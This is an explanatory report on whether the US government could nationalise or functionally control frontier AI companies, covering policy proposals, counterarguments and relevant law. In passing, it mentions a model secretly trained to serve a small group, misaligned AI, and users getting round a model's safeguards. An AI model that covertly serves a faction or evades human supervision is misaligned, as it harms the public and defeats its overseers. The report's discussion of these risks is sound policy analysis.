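# Could Frontier AI Development Be Nationalised, and Who Would Start It?

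## What does nationalising frontier AI development mean?

A state nationalises a private business when it takes the business or its assets into public ownership. Governments have done this to railways, banks and oil fields, either by purchase or by decree. People use the word more loosely for artificial intelligence (AI), because a government could direct the most advanced AI work in its country without owning any of it. Much of the argument over whether nationalisation is coming, or has already started, is about whether direction without ownership counts.

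Nationalisation would involve a few frontier companies, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These models can write, program, do research and perform many other tasks, whereas older AI software did a single job. As of late 2026, the main American frontier companies are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google (through Google DeepMind), Elon Musk's xAI and Meta. The heads of all five signed a voluntary accord on AI with President Trump in September, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Jensen Huang of Nvidia also signed, but his company supplies the industry with chips and is not usually counted as a frontier company.

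These firms are structured differently, which would matter to anyone trying to take them over. At Google and Meta, AI is one of several businesses and is used in most of the others, while OpenAI and Anthropic exist to build AI. Anthropic has had public shareholders since mid-November, when it held the biggest initial public offering in history, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*.

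### What a state would have to control

A state that wanted to run frontier AI development would first need the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Weights are data, so a copy works as well as the original, and a government that takes custody of one copy does not take the model away from anyone who holds another.

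Computing power is harder to move. It sits in data centres full of specialised chips, which frontier companies often rent from cloud providers. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* suggests that the AI company, its cloud provider and the government may end up sharing effective control over a model's release.

A state that takes over a lab's weights and chips gets its current model, but the next one depends on the people who know how to train it, and they can resign. Writing about China, The Cairo Review warns that a nationalised laboratory could lose its best researchers and fall behind even with privileged access to state computing power. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard (2026), who spent a few years on the technical side of a frontier company, also considers what a government would acquire. He assumes that a sufficiently motivated government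 can rewrite any law that stands in its way, and asks what happens after it decides to act.

Frontier AI development also involves decisions about what to train, when to stop, who gets access and when to release. A government can take over some of these decisions without acquiring the weights or chips or employing the staff, so ownership and control need separate names.

Formal nationalisation means the state takes ownership of a company or its assets, with or without the owners' consent. Functional control means the state makes the decisive choices while ownership stays private; many writers call this "soft nationalisation". A government can have either one without the other. The US government agreed to provide up to $8.9 billion for roughly 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel, one of 41 companies in which it now holds stakes, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in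 41 private businesses*. A tenth of the shares does not by itself let officials run Intel. At U.S. Steel, the government holds a "golden share", a special share that lets it veto some corporate decisions. That power comes from the terms of the deal and does not depend on the size of its holding.

### A ladder of control

Between leaving a company alone and taking it over lie many intermediate powers. Seven of them, roughly from light to heavy, cover most of what people have tried or proposed for AI:

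1. A reporting duty obliges a company to tell the government what it is building. President Biden imposed one in 2023 under the Defense Production Act (DPA), a law of 1950 that lets the president direct private production for national defence. As The Cairo Review recounts, developers of powerful models had to share safety-test results and information about large computing clusters.
2. Testing before release gives officials a look at a model before the public gets it. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary 30-day route for companies to grant the government such access.
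3. A veto over release lets the state keep a finished model off the market. The nearest American case is Fable 5, an Anthropic model to which the government temporarily restricted access in 2026 because it believed that users could get round the safeguards. The Cairo Review found it unclear, even afterwards, who has the authority to make such a decision.
4. A priority order compels a company to serve the government first, or to serve it at all. Inside Telecom, in *State, Pentagon Want to Seize Control of Frontier AI Labs*, reported that officials were considering wartime powers to compel access to private AI systems. That is thin evidence, from a trade outlet, and it concerns an option under discussion.
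5. A shareholding makes the state a part-owner. OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the US government a 5 per cent stake, according to Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*.
6. A state-chartered single project would merge all the frontier AI development in a country or alliance into one programme, under state control or a state charter. In the United States this remains an idea, and its best-known version is "The Project", which the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner described in 2024.
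7. Seizure takes the company, or its weights and data centres, away from the owners. The journalist Spencer Ackerman demanded public ownership in October, in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), on the ground that oligarchs should not hold a weapon of mass destruction. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn also mentions "potential nationalization" in connection with superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. The Cairo Review takes the phrase as an early sign of contingency planning.

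A government can adopt these measures in any order and use several at once. Shareholding is hard to rank among them because the control it gives depends on the size of the stake and its voting rights. A 5 per cent stake without votes gives the state less control than a veto over release, while a 51 per cent stake with votes gives it nearly complete control.

The Cairo Review describes the likely American path as a series of stages in which share ownership plays little part. First, the government learns what the companies are doing through reports and evaluations. Next, it attaches conditions to training runs and releases. Then it draws the companies into defence work, with classified development and priority access to chips and power. Outright takeover becomes a serious option only if the government finds these steps inadequate, or after a crisis.

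### Where nationalisation begins

Analysts who agree on the facts still disagree about whether nationalisation has started. Kalash (2026) argues in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* that it has. He thinks governments in most democracies are unlikely to seize a frontier company, but that nationalisation normally begins with equity stakes, subsidies, dependence on government contracts, export controls and national-security vetoes. He also cites reports that India may take a small stake in the AI company Sarvam in return for public support. Masnick (2026), on the technology site Techdirt, likewise used "nationalizing industries" to describe the Trump administration's stakes in Intel and U.S. Steel and its interest in shares of AI companies. According to the Cairo Review, the United States is not close to formal nationalisation, but soft nationalisation is already under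 way.

The dispute is partly about whether to measure nationalisation by ownership or by who makes the decisions. The OpenAI talks look like a step towards nationalisation if ownership is the measure, while the Fable 5 restriction looks like only a regulatory dispute. The restriction is the bigger step if what matters is who decides, because it overrode a company's judgement that its product was ready, whereas a small passive stake changes no decision about any model.

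Consent also complicates the definition. The June order requests early access but does not require it, yet The Cairo Review relays reports that several AI executives now believe the government expects it of them. A company may comply because it agrees or because it fears the consequences of refusing, and outsiders can't easily tell which.

The broad usage of "nationalisation" includes too much. If procurement and export controls are enough, then much of the defence industry is already on its way to nationalisation, and the word no longer identifies anything unusual about AI. Most industries are heavily regulated without anyone calling them nationalised. The narrow usage leaves out too much, because a government could decide every training run and every release without formally nationalising anything. Separating functional control from formal nationalisation resolves most of the confusion.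 A reporting duty is regulation, a binding veto over release is one element of functional control, and a 5 per cent stake is part-ownership, well short of formal nationalisation.

### Three early versions of the idea

Charles Jennings, who had run an AI company that worked with the California Institute of Technology, made an early public case for nationalisation in Politico in 2023. His essay, which Portside republished as *There's Only One Way To Control AI*, called on the United States to "nationalize key parts of AI". He meant the most advanced models, which he compared to nuclear reactors. He thought ordinary regulation would be too slow and a pause would mainly help China. He proposed a "Humane AI Commission" of experts, as apolitical as possible, and imagined the president announcing an emergency plan within 100 days of the 2025 inauguration. The Associated Press reports that the president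 who took office has instead encouraged "self-policing" by the industry.

Aschenbrenner published his version in June 2024 in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness*. Unlike Jennings, who had made a proposal, he mainly offered a forecast that "by 27/28 we'll get some form of government AGI project". AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual work, though definitions vary. He expected officials to move slowly at first and then suddenly, as they had when Covid arrived in early 2020. Successive leaps in capability would persuade scientists and officials that superintelligence was near, some frightening demonstration would follow, and the discovery of Chinese spies inside the leading companies might finally prompt the government to act. By late 2026, 2027 or 2028, a core team of a few hundred researchers would move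 to a secure site.

Aschenbrenner predicted a single AI project under the government's functional control, but left open who would hold the shares. He wrote that the project need not look like "literal nationalization", though he added in brackets that it might. He expected something closer to the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps a joint venture between cloud providers, AI companies and the government that would make the work "functionally a project of the national security state". The leading companies would merge "voluntarily" (his quotation marks). Readers often take this as a prediction of seizure, and Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, describes it as a call for the largest peacetime industrial nationalisation in American history. In early December 2026 the companies are still separate and competing with each other, though the period his prediction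 covers has not ended.

In August 2024 the research group Convergence Analysis answered him with *Soft Nationalization*. The paper agreed that national security concerns would draw the US government in, but disagreed about the form its involvement would take. It argued that a frontier industry with more than $1 trillion in private funding and tens of thousands of participants was too unlike the wartime atomic bomb programme to be treated the same way. It expected Washington to add powers one at a time as circumstances seemed to demand, and to nationalise the industry fully only as a last resort.

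The paper listed thirteen sets of such powers, which it called levers, each ranging from mild to severe. Government oversight, for example, ranged from monitoring to permanent officials inside the companies. The shareholding lever ran from a minority stake of 10 to 25 per cent, through golden shares and majority ownership, to a complete buyout. Convergence Analysis also sketched three scenarios with rising levels of state control. The government bought a company outright only in the last, and even then it was a small biotechnology firm whose software had made bioweapons easy to design.

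Events since then fit this account better than the other two, because new powers have arrived one at a time, often in response to a particular scare. But this forecast was also the easiest of the three to get right. Biden's reporting order already existed when the paper came out, and almost any further measure would count in the forecast's favour. The forecast also gives little indication of how far up the ladder the process will go, or how quickly.

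### Cartels and the first move

All three versions give the government the central role, though Aschenbrenner's "voluntary" merger leaves some room for the companies. By late 2026 the companies themselves were asking for limits. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that on 30 November OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for AI developers to agree on how far superintelligence may surpass people. Hours earlier Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked for the US government to have the power to temporarily halt the development of dangerous models, according to The Business Times.

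Altman and Brockman's proposal points towards what economists would call a cartel, an agreement between competitors to limit output, prices or the pace of development. The word usually implies wrongdoing, but rivals who slow down together out of fear for public safety can also meet the definition. A commitment by frontier companies to slow the growth of AI capabilities is a pacing agreement. Competition law might punish one, so the companies might want an antitrust exemption, a legal permission to coordinate, which they would have to seek from the government.

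The first question is whether companies could start the process that ends in state control, either by forming a cartel that needs the state's help or by asking for state power directly, as Amodei has. The second is whether governments would impose that control on unwilling companies. The answers may differ for functional control and formal nationalisation, because a company can welcome a government that slows its rivals but still resist one that tries to take ownership of it.

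## Why do some people want state control of AI development, and why do others oppose it?

People who want the state to take charge of frontier AI have at least three reasons. Some fear that foreign governments will steal the technology (the security case), some think that competition makes companies careless (the safety case), and some object to private owners holding so much power and wealth (the ownership case). Each case calls for a different remedy. A government can guard a data centre without buying shares in it, and a public dividend would not slow a training run. Opponents often answer all three cases at once, but an argument that refutes one may not refute the others.

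### Protecting the weights

A thief who copies a model's weights gets the model without paying to train it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that companies may be unable to keep out a determined state without government help. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, went further and urged a programme to reach AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project that built the atomic bomb.

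*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note from Forethought, a group that studies the effects of advanced AI, compares one merged project with several competing ones. A merged project would have fewer security systems to breach and would probably get the government's best protection. But it would also be a more valuable target, so attacks might be more serious and come earlier. Larger projects also have more of some weak points, such as staff and buildings, so a very large project could be easier to get into than a few small ones.

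Forethought concludes that theft would become harder but the motive for it would grow. The added difficulty might make a criminal group give up, but China has the resources to keep trying and would have a new reason to.

RAND's finding supports government help, which need not mean government control. Officials could protect several companies, or require them to meet a strict standard at their own expense. A merger is necessary for security only if the state can protect one project well enough but not several. Forethought sees no reason in principle why that should be so, but says its analysis was not written by security experts and lists this among the ways it could be wrong.

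There is also a security case for public ownership without a merger. The *National Security Case for AI* (2024) argues that relying on a few unregulated national champions is itself a security risk. It proposes publicly owned cloud infrastructure, data and model development, along with utility-style regulation to keep private companies competing.

### Ending the race between companies

A company that holds back a model for more testing risks losing customers to a rival that doesn't. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that Anthropic's safety policy at the time allowed it to lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer was getting ahead. A single project could set one threshold for stopping work, without worrying that a competitor would carry on past it.

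Forethought agrees that a merger would reduce racing between companies, but perhaps by less than it seems, because teams inside one project can still compete. Rivalry also improves safety in some ways, because companies look for faults in each other's systems, publish safety research to appear responsible, and build safer products if customers can tell the difference.

Regulation could also restrain the companies, so the fair comparison is between a merged project and several well-regulated ones. Forethought suggests, for example, that a central body might have to approve any attempt to train a significantly more capable model. This would give people who favour a merger on safety grounds much of what they want, while leaving the companies separate. But good regulation is hard to write for a new kind of risk, and if it fails, the argument for merging gets stronger.

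### Would a merger buy time for caution?

Merging the American AI projects would end the race at home but not the race with China. Supporters of a merger can answer that a single project, with all the country's computing power behind it, would be far enough ahead to slow down at the dangerous moment, when AI begins to exceed human abilities. On this reasoning, going faster now would build a longer lead, which would leave more time to pause later.

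The American lead over China is the gap between the dates when each country reaches a given level of capability, and merging American AI companies could move both dates. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the United States would reach some dangerous level of capability in 30 months and China in 42, a lead of 12 months. If pooling computing power saves the Americans 6 months and China does not react, the lead grows to 18 months. But if China responds by merging its own companies and saves 8 months, the lead shrinks to 10 and both countries reach that level sooner. If Chinese spies copy an American model's weights, the lead on that model disappears.

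Forethought gives reasons to doubt even the American gain. A merged project would probably be more bureaucratic and might innovate less. China might centralise faster, or try to slow the Americans down, for instance by blockading Taiwan. Forethought does not claim to know the overall effect, but its best guess is that the race with China would intensify.

A longer lead also helps only if someone decides to use it to slow down or pause. A government that had merged an industry to beat China would find it politically awkward to stop while ahead. The Commission's 2024 proposal was for a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, which leaves little room for a pause. Hastings-Woodhouse recalls that several Manhattan Project scientists later blamed their haste on mistaken estimates of German and Soviet progress. Leaders of an AI project who similarly overestimated China's progress would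 think they weren't far enough ahead to pause.

For a merger to make AI development safer by this route, four things must be true:

1. Regulation could not restrain separate companies nearly as well.
2. Pooled computing power saves more time than bureaucracy and lost competition cost.
3. China speeds up by less than the United States does, and does not steal the weights.
4. The project's leaders can recognise the danger, have the authority to stop, and will use it while a rival is catching up.

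None of these four premises is far-fetched, but the argument needs all of them. Someone who gave each a 70 per cent chance, and treated them as independent, would put the chance that all four are true at about 24 per cent. They are not really independent, since a competent government would make both the second and the fourth more likely. But such a government would probably also be good at regulating separate companies, which makes the first less likely.

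Some people who fear losing control of AI like the idea of a merger because they expect the merged project to move slowly. Their argument doesn't need the second condition, but it relies more on the third, because a slow American project keeps its lead only if China slows down too.

### Who should own it?

Others object to private ownership itself. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the public own half of the big AI companies, to share the profits and to give the government votes on their boards. The same week, President Trump spoke of a "partnership" that might pay dividends to Americans, according to *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (Ma, 2026).

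The data scientist Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) share the senator's aims but doubt that shares would achieve them. In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, they argue that public shareholding ties the public interest to company profits. If a state fund doubles in value when the chipmaker Nvidia does, its managers will promote chip sales as keenly as any private investor. They say Norway's oil holdings have made its government slower to act on climate change without making the oil companies greener. They would instead tax data centres' energy use and fund publicly run AI models to compete with the private ones. Switzerland has built such a model, Apertus, though they admit that it doesn't seriously compete with the leading companies' models on performance.

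Free-market critics also prefer taxes to shares. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an essay by Adam Thierer, recommends broad taxes and generally applicable rules. The Cato Institute (2026) argues that it is too early to pick winners, because AI in 2026 is at about the same stage as the internet was in 1996.

Much of the effect of state ownership depends on the kind of share. Kim's *Why we need a TVA for AI* describes proposals for publicly held shares without votes and for golden shares with a veto when public safety is at risk. Non-voting shares would spread the profits, but the state would still want the share price to rise. A golden share largely avoids this problem, because the government can block a dangerous decision and makes no money by approving it.

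By August, Schneier and Sanders were ready to go much further and nationalise OpenAI and Anthropic if the companies failed. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* argues that frontier models may never make a lasting profit. They are expensive to train, go out of date within months and closely resemble one another, while open-source and Chinese developers give away models only a few months behind. Under their proposal, the government would split each company in two. National laboratories would develop the models under congressional oversight, and the data centres would operate like public water or electricity utilities. The models would carry no paid promotion and use only properly licensed training data.

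This is more consistent with their June essay than it seems, since a public agency has no share price to protect. But their condition has not been met. Investors backed a record share offering by Anthropic in November, and although that does not prove the company will make money, it does not amount to a rejection. Pay is another weakness in the plan. Schneier and Sanders value the companies largely for their scientists, yet they would cut salaries to civil-service levels and let anyone who objected leave.

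Spencer Ackerman uses the AI industry's own arguments to make the case for public ownership. In *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*, published in Forever Wars in late 2025, he noted that technology executives kept describing AI as vital to national security. If it is, he argued, it is too important to leave to a handful of billionaires. He thought people could use the executives' claim without believing it. He argued that when the AI bubble burst and the companies asked for a rescue, the government could use the Defense Production Act to take control on terms close to confiscation.

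A year later, some readers took Ackerman's October column for a bailout plan, and one pointed out that France had paid heavily for its nationalisations in the 1980s. Ackerman (2026) replied in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* that the owners should get nothing. He called it "a sovereignty question", meaning that the issue is who rules, not what a fair price would be.

Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* makes a similar complaint about legitimacy. It argues that nobody voted for companies to build machines that replace human labour, and that nobody would let an entrepreneur who had invented nuclear weapons decide how to use them. In September CBS asked Anthropic's Dario Amodei whether he would give the technology to the government. He answered that a government acting alone could misuse it "just as easily as a single company could". He preferred oversight by a combination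 of elected governments, which he thought would take years to arrange. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores a joint project of that kind.

Amodei has an obvious interest in that answer, but it does expose a gap in Ackerman's plan. Ackerman wants democratic control, but the Defense Production Act gives its powers to the president. Obsolete argues that a democratic process would first ask whether to build such systems at all. A president who seized the companies to build them faster would skip that question too, so this argument does not necessarily support nationalisation.

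### Power in one place

Forethought's main objection to a merger is that it would remove the outsiders best placed to notice abuse. Rival companies have the skill to detect a tampered model and a reason to expose it. Without those rivals, a small group in charge of the only advanced system could more easily train it to secretly serve the group. Competition also pushes companies to sell their best models, whereas a single project could keep its best for itself. Because there is only one president, a single project would probably have closer ties to the White House than any one of several projects. Forethought fears that these conditions would make a coup easier and, in the worst case, lead to a permanent dictatorship.

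David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, worries about more ordinary political misuse. Ma quotes his warning that public ownership would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" already under way. He imagines a government AI that rewrites history, spies on Americans and makes benefits depend on approved behaviour, and he expects conservatives to be among its targets. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI* argues that the greatest danger is AI "aligned with political power". NetChoice, which lobbies for technology companies, predicts that officials would use even a partial stake to influence models' answers.

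These warnings apply more to functional control than to a small passive stake. Anyone who fears political misuse therefore has at least as much reason to worry about informal pressure as about state shareholdings.

Supporters of state control can reply that power is already concentrated, as Hastings-Woodhouse argues, and that nobody elected the heads of the companies that hold it. Forethought accepts that a merger does less harm if power would concentrate anyway. But a state project would combine the most capable AI with command of armies and police forces, which companies do not have. Elections and courts would have to restrain that combined power.

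### The cost to innovation

Thierer's economic argument is that markets show which ideas work, because many firms try different ones and some succeed while others fail. Under state ownership, officials would decide which firms to support and which technical approaches to develop. The R Street Institute essay applies this argument to both "hard" nationalisation, meaning outright ownership, and "soft" nationalisation, meaning equity stakes and profit-sharing. The argument is much weaker for a passive stake.

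Frey (2025), in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise*, published by the IMF (2025), likewise argues that breakthroughs come from decentralised exploration. His example is Zelenograd, the Soviet answer to Silicon Valley, where officials in Moscow directed the work. In California, inventors moved between start-ups that were running many experiments at once. He borrows the economist Friedrich Hayek's point that planners struggle to gather knowledge scattered among the people doing the work. Soviet planners could manage standardised production but faltered when the technology was uncertain.

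Schneier and Sanders, by contrast, cite American public institutions that produced advances in spaceflight and nuclear power. They also think competing companies waste resources by training similar models. Merging the companies would lose little variety if the models are as alike as they say, but it could lose a great deal if the next advance depends on an approach that most researchers now dismiss. Zelenograd doesn't settle the matter, because it belonged to a wholly planned economy, while an American project would still have private suppliers and customers.

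### Forethought's verdict

Forethought thinks nobody should be confident that centralising would be good. Its best guess is that a merger is "probably net bad", because the extra concentration of power outweighs uncertain gains in safety and security. That judgement rests partly on its authors' estimate that the chance of doom from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend, is below 10 per cent. Someone who put the chance at 50 per cent could accept nearly all of their reasoning and still want a merger, if it reduced that risk even modestly.

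They also reject the argument that centralisation is coming anyway, so people should concentrate on doing it well. Rising training costs will reduce the number of projects, but not necessarily to one. If the revenue from AGI is more than double the cost of training it, two projects can split the revenue and both cover their costs. Governments will want to be closely involved, but they can do that through defence contracts and partnerships. The authors take more seriously the possibility that a project could pull far ahead by using AI to improve AI and end up as the only one. They would counter this by making the leader sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best.

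Forethought thinks the difference between a good and a bad single project is bigger than the difference between one project and several. So the design of a single project matters even to people who would rather not have one.

### Designing a safer single project

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the United States should centralise AGI development. She interviewed experts in AI safety and governance and proposed seven features to reduce the risks if it does.

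| Feature | How it would work | Failure it should prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Information escalation | Technical staff report at fixed intervals, after each set increase in computing power, and when a model shows a listed capability; dissenters get protection | Leaders learn of a danger too late, or staff keep quiet |
| Pause protocols | Any technical worker can halt a training run; longer pauses need senior approval | A dangerous run continues while people wait for permission |
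| Board oversight | Civilian technical experts, with binding powers from Congress, approve major steps | Leaders overrule or ignore expert advice |
| Audit and risk monitoring | Separate teams check the safety work and estimate the risk | People who manage the risk judge their own success |
| Geopolitics division | Analysts outside the development teams track rivals and plan for crises | Exaggerated reports of foreign progress justify haste |
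| Verification project | A national laboratory develops ways to check compliance with a treaty | Rivals want to slow down but can't trust each other to do it |
| Automated research plan | The board limits what AI researchers may do and how far they may speed up the work | Research outruns human supervision |

Several of the features have precedents elsewhere. Toyota, for example, lets anyone on a production line pull a cord to stop it. Giving every technical worker the same power over a training run creates a risk of sabotage, but Hastings-Woodhouse accepts some of that risk because workers who spot a danger might not have time to ask permission.

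The most demanding rule requires safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. Technical teams would have to present one before training a major model, using it internally or giving it wider access, and the board would need more than a simple majority to approve it. Hastings-Woodhouse says nobody yet knows how to write a full safety case for models significantly more advanced than those of 2025, so she expects a project that followed her rules to pause, probably more than once. Pausing would test the fourth condition for a safer merger, the leaders' willingness to stop while a rival catches up.

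Most of these features guard against accidents and bad judgement, but do less to stop leaders who want to misuse the project. Hastings-Woodhouse leaves the wider problem of concentrated power outside her paper, although she wants a plan for dealing with an attempted coup from within. Forethought suggests limiting the project's power by having it do only the initial training and safety testing, then share models close to its best with private companies that would adapt and sell them. Rules could also bar the project from political lobbying or investing in the media.

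Such limits would be government policy, which the government could change. A company that stops selling good products loses customers to its rivals, but a single project would have no rivals. Forethought had not seen a plan that would reliably stop a project from ignoring its checks once it was powerful enough to do so.

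## What legal powers could the US government use to take over an AI company?

Existing law gives the president many ways to pressure an AI company but almost no way to take ownership of one. Statutes let the government demand information, block exports, get priority access to a service, or freeze assets with a foreign connection. A 1948 law also lets the president occupy a plant if its owner refuses to fill a military order. These powers could give the government a fair amount of practical control, but formally nationalising an unwilling company would almost certainly require an act of Congress and a great deal of money.

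### Secrets, patents and exports

The mildest powers restrict the spread of knowledge, and Congress wrote most of them for other technologies. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office can order an inventor to keep an invention secret, and withhold the patent, if a defence agency thinks publication would harm national security. The inventor can claim compensation. But these orders apply only to inventions in patent applications, so they don't cover training methods that a company keeps as trade secrets.

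The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 restricts information about the design of atomic weapons and the production of nuclear material, even if a private citizen worked it out without government help. In 1979 a judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, and the government dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere. The Act might apply to the owner of a model that could produce a detailed atomic weapon design, but it does not cover AI research in general. The executive order on classification covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls, including work done for it under contract, so officials cannot simply classify a company's own work.

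Section 1498 of title 28 of the US Code lets the government use any patented invention without the owner's permission. The owner can sue for "reasonable and entire compensation" but cannot get a court to stop the use. An agency could use this power to copy a patented chip design, but it would help little with a frontier model, because it gives no right to obtain what the owner has kept secret, such as the model's weights.

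Export controls have a more direct effect on AI companies. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence before anyone sends listed software or technology abroad, or shares listed technology with a foreign national inside the United States. In January 2025 the Biden administration added the weights of the most advanced closed models to the list, and in May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. A new version could stop a company from running its best model in overseas data centres and keep many of its researchers from accessing the weights. The company would struggle to challenge such a rule, because Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the usual court review of agency action, although the company could still bring constitutional claims. But the Commerce Department cannot use this power to make the company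 serve the government or to take the model.

### What remains of the Defense Production Act

Title II of the Defense Production Act of 1950 allowed the government to requisition property, the power a president would most want in a takeover. Congress let it expire in 1953, along with the titles on prices and wages, labour disputes and credit, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. Titles I, III and VII survive.

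They are also temporary. The Act was due to expire on 30 September 2026, but a stopgap spending law extended it to 11 December (Congressional Record, 2026). President Trump signed that law on 2 September, according to Mondaq's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026). Government funding also runs out on 11 December, and Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) lists another short funding extension, possibly into January or March, among the likely outcomes.

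The government would keep some of its powers if the Defense Production Act lapsed, as it did in October and November 2025. Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders* explains that agencies cannot award new priority contracts during a lapse but can arguably still place orders under old ones. Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) notes that some provisions never expire, including those on voluntary agreements between companies and the review of foreign investment. The government got its golden share in U.S. Steel through a foreign investment review when a Japanese company bought the steelmaker. Officials could not use the same route with a frontier AI company that has no foreign buyer.

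Title VII of the Act lets officials require reports, inspect records and property, and take sworn testimony when administering the Act requires it. Biden relied on this title for his reporting rule, which Trump later rescinded. An official could argue that model weights are data and can therefore be demanded as "information", but the power exists to help the government administer the Act. A court would probably distinguish inspecting a model from keeping a working copy to use.

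Title III of the Defense Production Act lets the president use loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies to expand production for national defence. The government can also install its own equipment in private plants, so it could in principle own the chips inside a company's data centre. Companies don't have to take the money, but any that do must accept its conditions.

The sums are small by the standards of frontier AI. Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) reports that the fund behind these incentives can carry over no more than $750 million a year, and that purchases and subsidies above $50 million to fix any one industrial shortfall normally need an act of Congress. But the Pentagon has asked for about $30.4 billion for the 2027 fiscal year, mostly for goods such as munitions, chemicals and minerals. In 2025, Congress set aside $1 billion without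 further direction in the statute. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reports that the administration has spent some of it on gas pipelines, power lines and coal plants. A president who declared data centres essential to defence could probably subsidise them in the same way.

Title I of the Defense Production Act has two parts. The first lets the government go ahead of a company's other customers. If the Pentagon places a priority order for access to a model, the company must serve it before anyone else. Agencies use this power routinely, including for software.

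The second part is much broader and almost untested. It lets the president make a company accept a contract. It also lets him allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever terms he thinks national defence requires. Officials used it to ration copper and aluminium during the Korean War. It could let the president direct computing power to one AI company and away from another, which would affect who builds the next model more than any order about the current one. To control a material's general distribution in the civilian market, he would first have to find that it was scarce, critical and essential to defence, and that defence needs could not otherwise be met without seriously disrupting civilian supply, which might well be true of advanced chips.

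In April, the House Financial Services Committee voted 41 to 0 to approve a bill that would extend the Act to 2031 and narrow Title I. The president could give priority orders only during a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. The Congressional Research Service thinks this could restrict presidents, but the restriction looks modest because a president can declare a national emergency himself. The Senate had no matching bill in August.

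### Could an order change a model or obtain its weights?

The best guide is *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026), which Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, wrote the day after the Pentagon threatened to use the Act against the company. He distinguishes two easily confused demands the government might make: that the company provide its existing model without the contract terms that forbid some uses, or that it retrain the model to stop refusing requests.

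The government can argue that the first demand changes only the terms of sale, not the model's weights or capabilities, and that Title I lets the president set conditions. The company can answer that its limits on use are part of the service and that it sells no unrestricted version to anyone, so the order asks for a new product. The Act does not clearly authorise orders for new products. James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, has pointed out that agencies claim the power to order products a company doesn't normally make, but that Congress should have stated this power plainly if it meant to grant it. The regulations help the company a little, since they normally let it refuse an order for an item it does not supply, although the Commerce Department can direct otherwise. Rozenshtein thinks neither side is certain to win and that the breadth of the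 allocation power arguably favours the government.

Retraining is harder to justify because a retrained model looks much more like a new product, although government lawyers could rely on the Act's definition of services, which includes the development of critical technology. Under the major questions doctrine, courts doubt that vague statutory language gives officials vast powers. Rozenshtein notes that the Supreme Court had just used the doctrine against the core of Trump's emergency tariffs.

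He compares the demand to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused the government's request because Congress had chosen not to grant that authority. The FBI was relying on a much weaker statute, so the government would have a stronger case against an AI company. But the company would have a free-speech argument. If training a model involves editorial choices, an order to remove its refusals might force the company to express values it rejects. The Supreme Court accepted in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that some algorithmic curation is protected expression, though several justices doubted how far that protection extends.

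jhallard adds a technical difficulty. Nobody fully understands how a model's refusals relate to its abilities, so an official may be unable to specify the product he is ordering. An order for a thousand ventilators has a clear test of compliance. An order for the same model with the same intelligence and fewer refusals does not, and a reluctant company could deliver something mediocre and say it had done its best.

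The same two readings apply to making a company hand over its model weights. On the broad reading, the president can allocate weights because they are technical information, some of which the Act includes in its definition of "materials". On the narrow reading, a company that sells only access to a model does not supply its weights. The narrow reading looks stronger for OpenAI's or Anthropic's main models. It would protect Meta less, at least for the kinds of model whose weights it has already published.

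A company would probably not defy such an order, because wilful refusal is a crime. Rozenshtein expects it to comply under protest and ask a judge for a temporary order within days. He also notes that the threat alone may be enough, since a company that cannot predict the ruling has a reason to settle.

### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president who has declared a national emergency block transactions and freeze property. The threat behind the emergency must come largely from outside the United States, and the property must involve some foreign interest. Government lawyers have read "interest" broadly, and frontier companies have foreign investors and customers, so an aggressive administration might try to use the Act against one.

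The government could then freeze the company, which would stop it from operating but would not let the government run it. The president can take title to property under this Act only when the United States is in armed hostilities or under attack, and only from foreign persons, organisations or countries involved on the other side. The president could not use this power to take shares from American shareholders.

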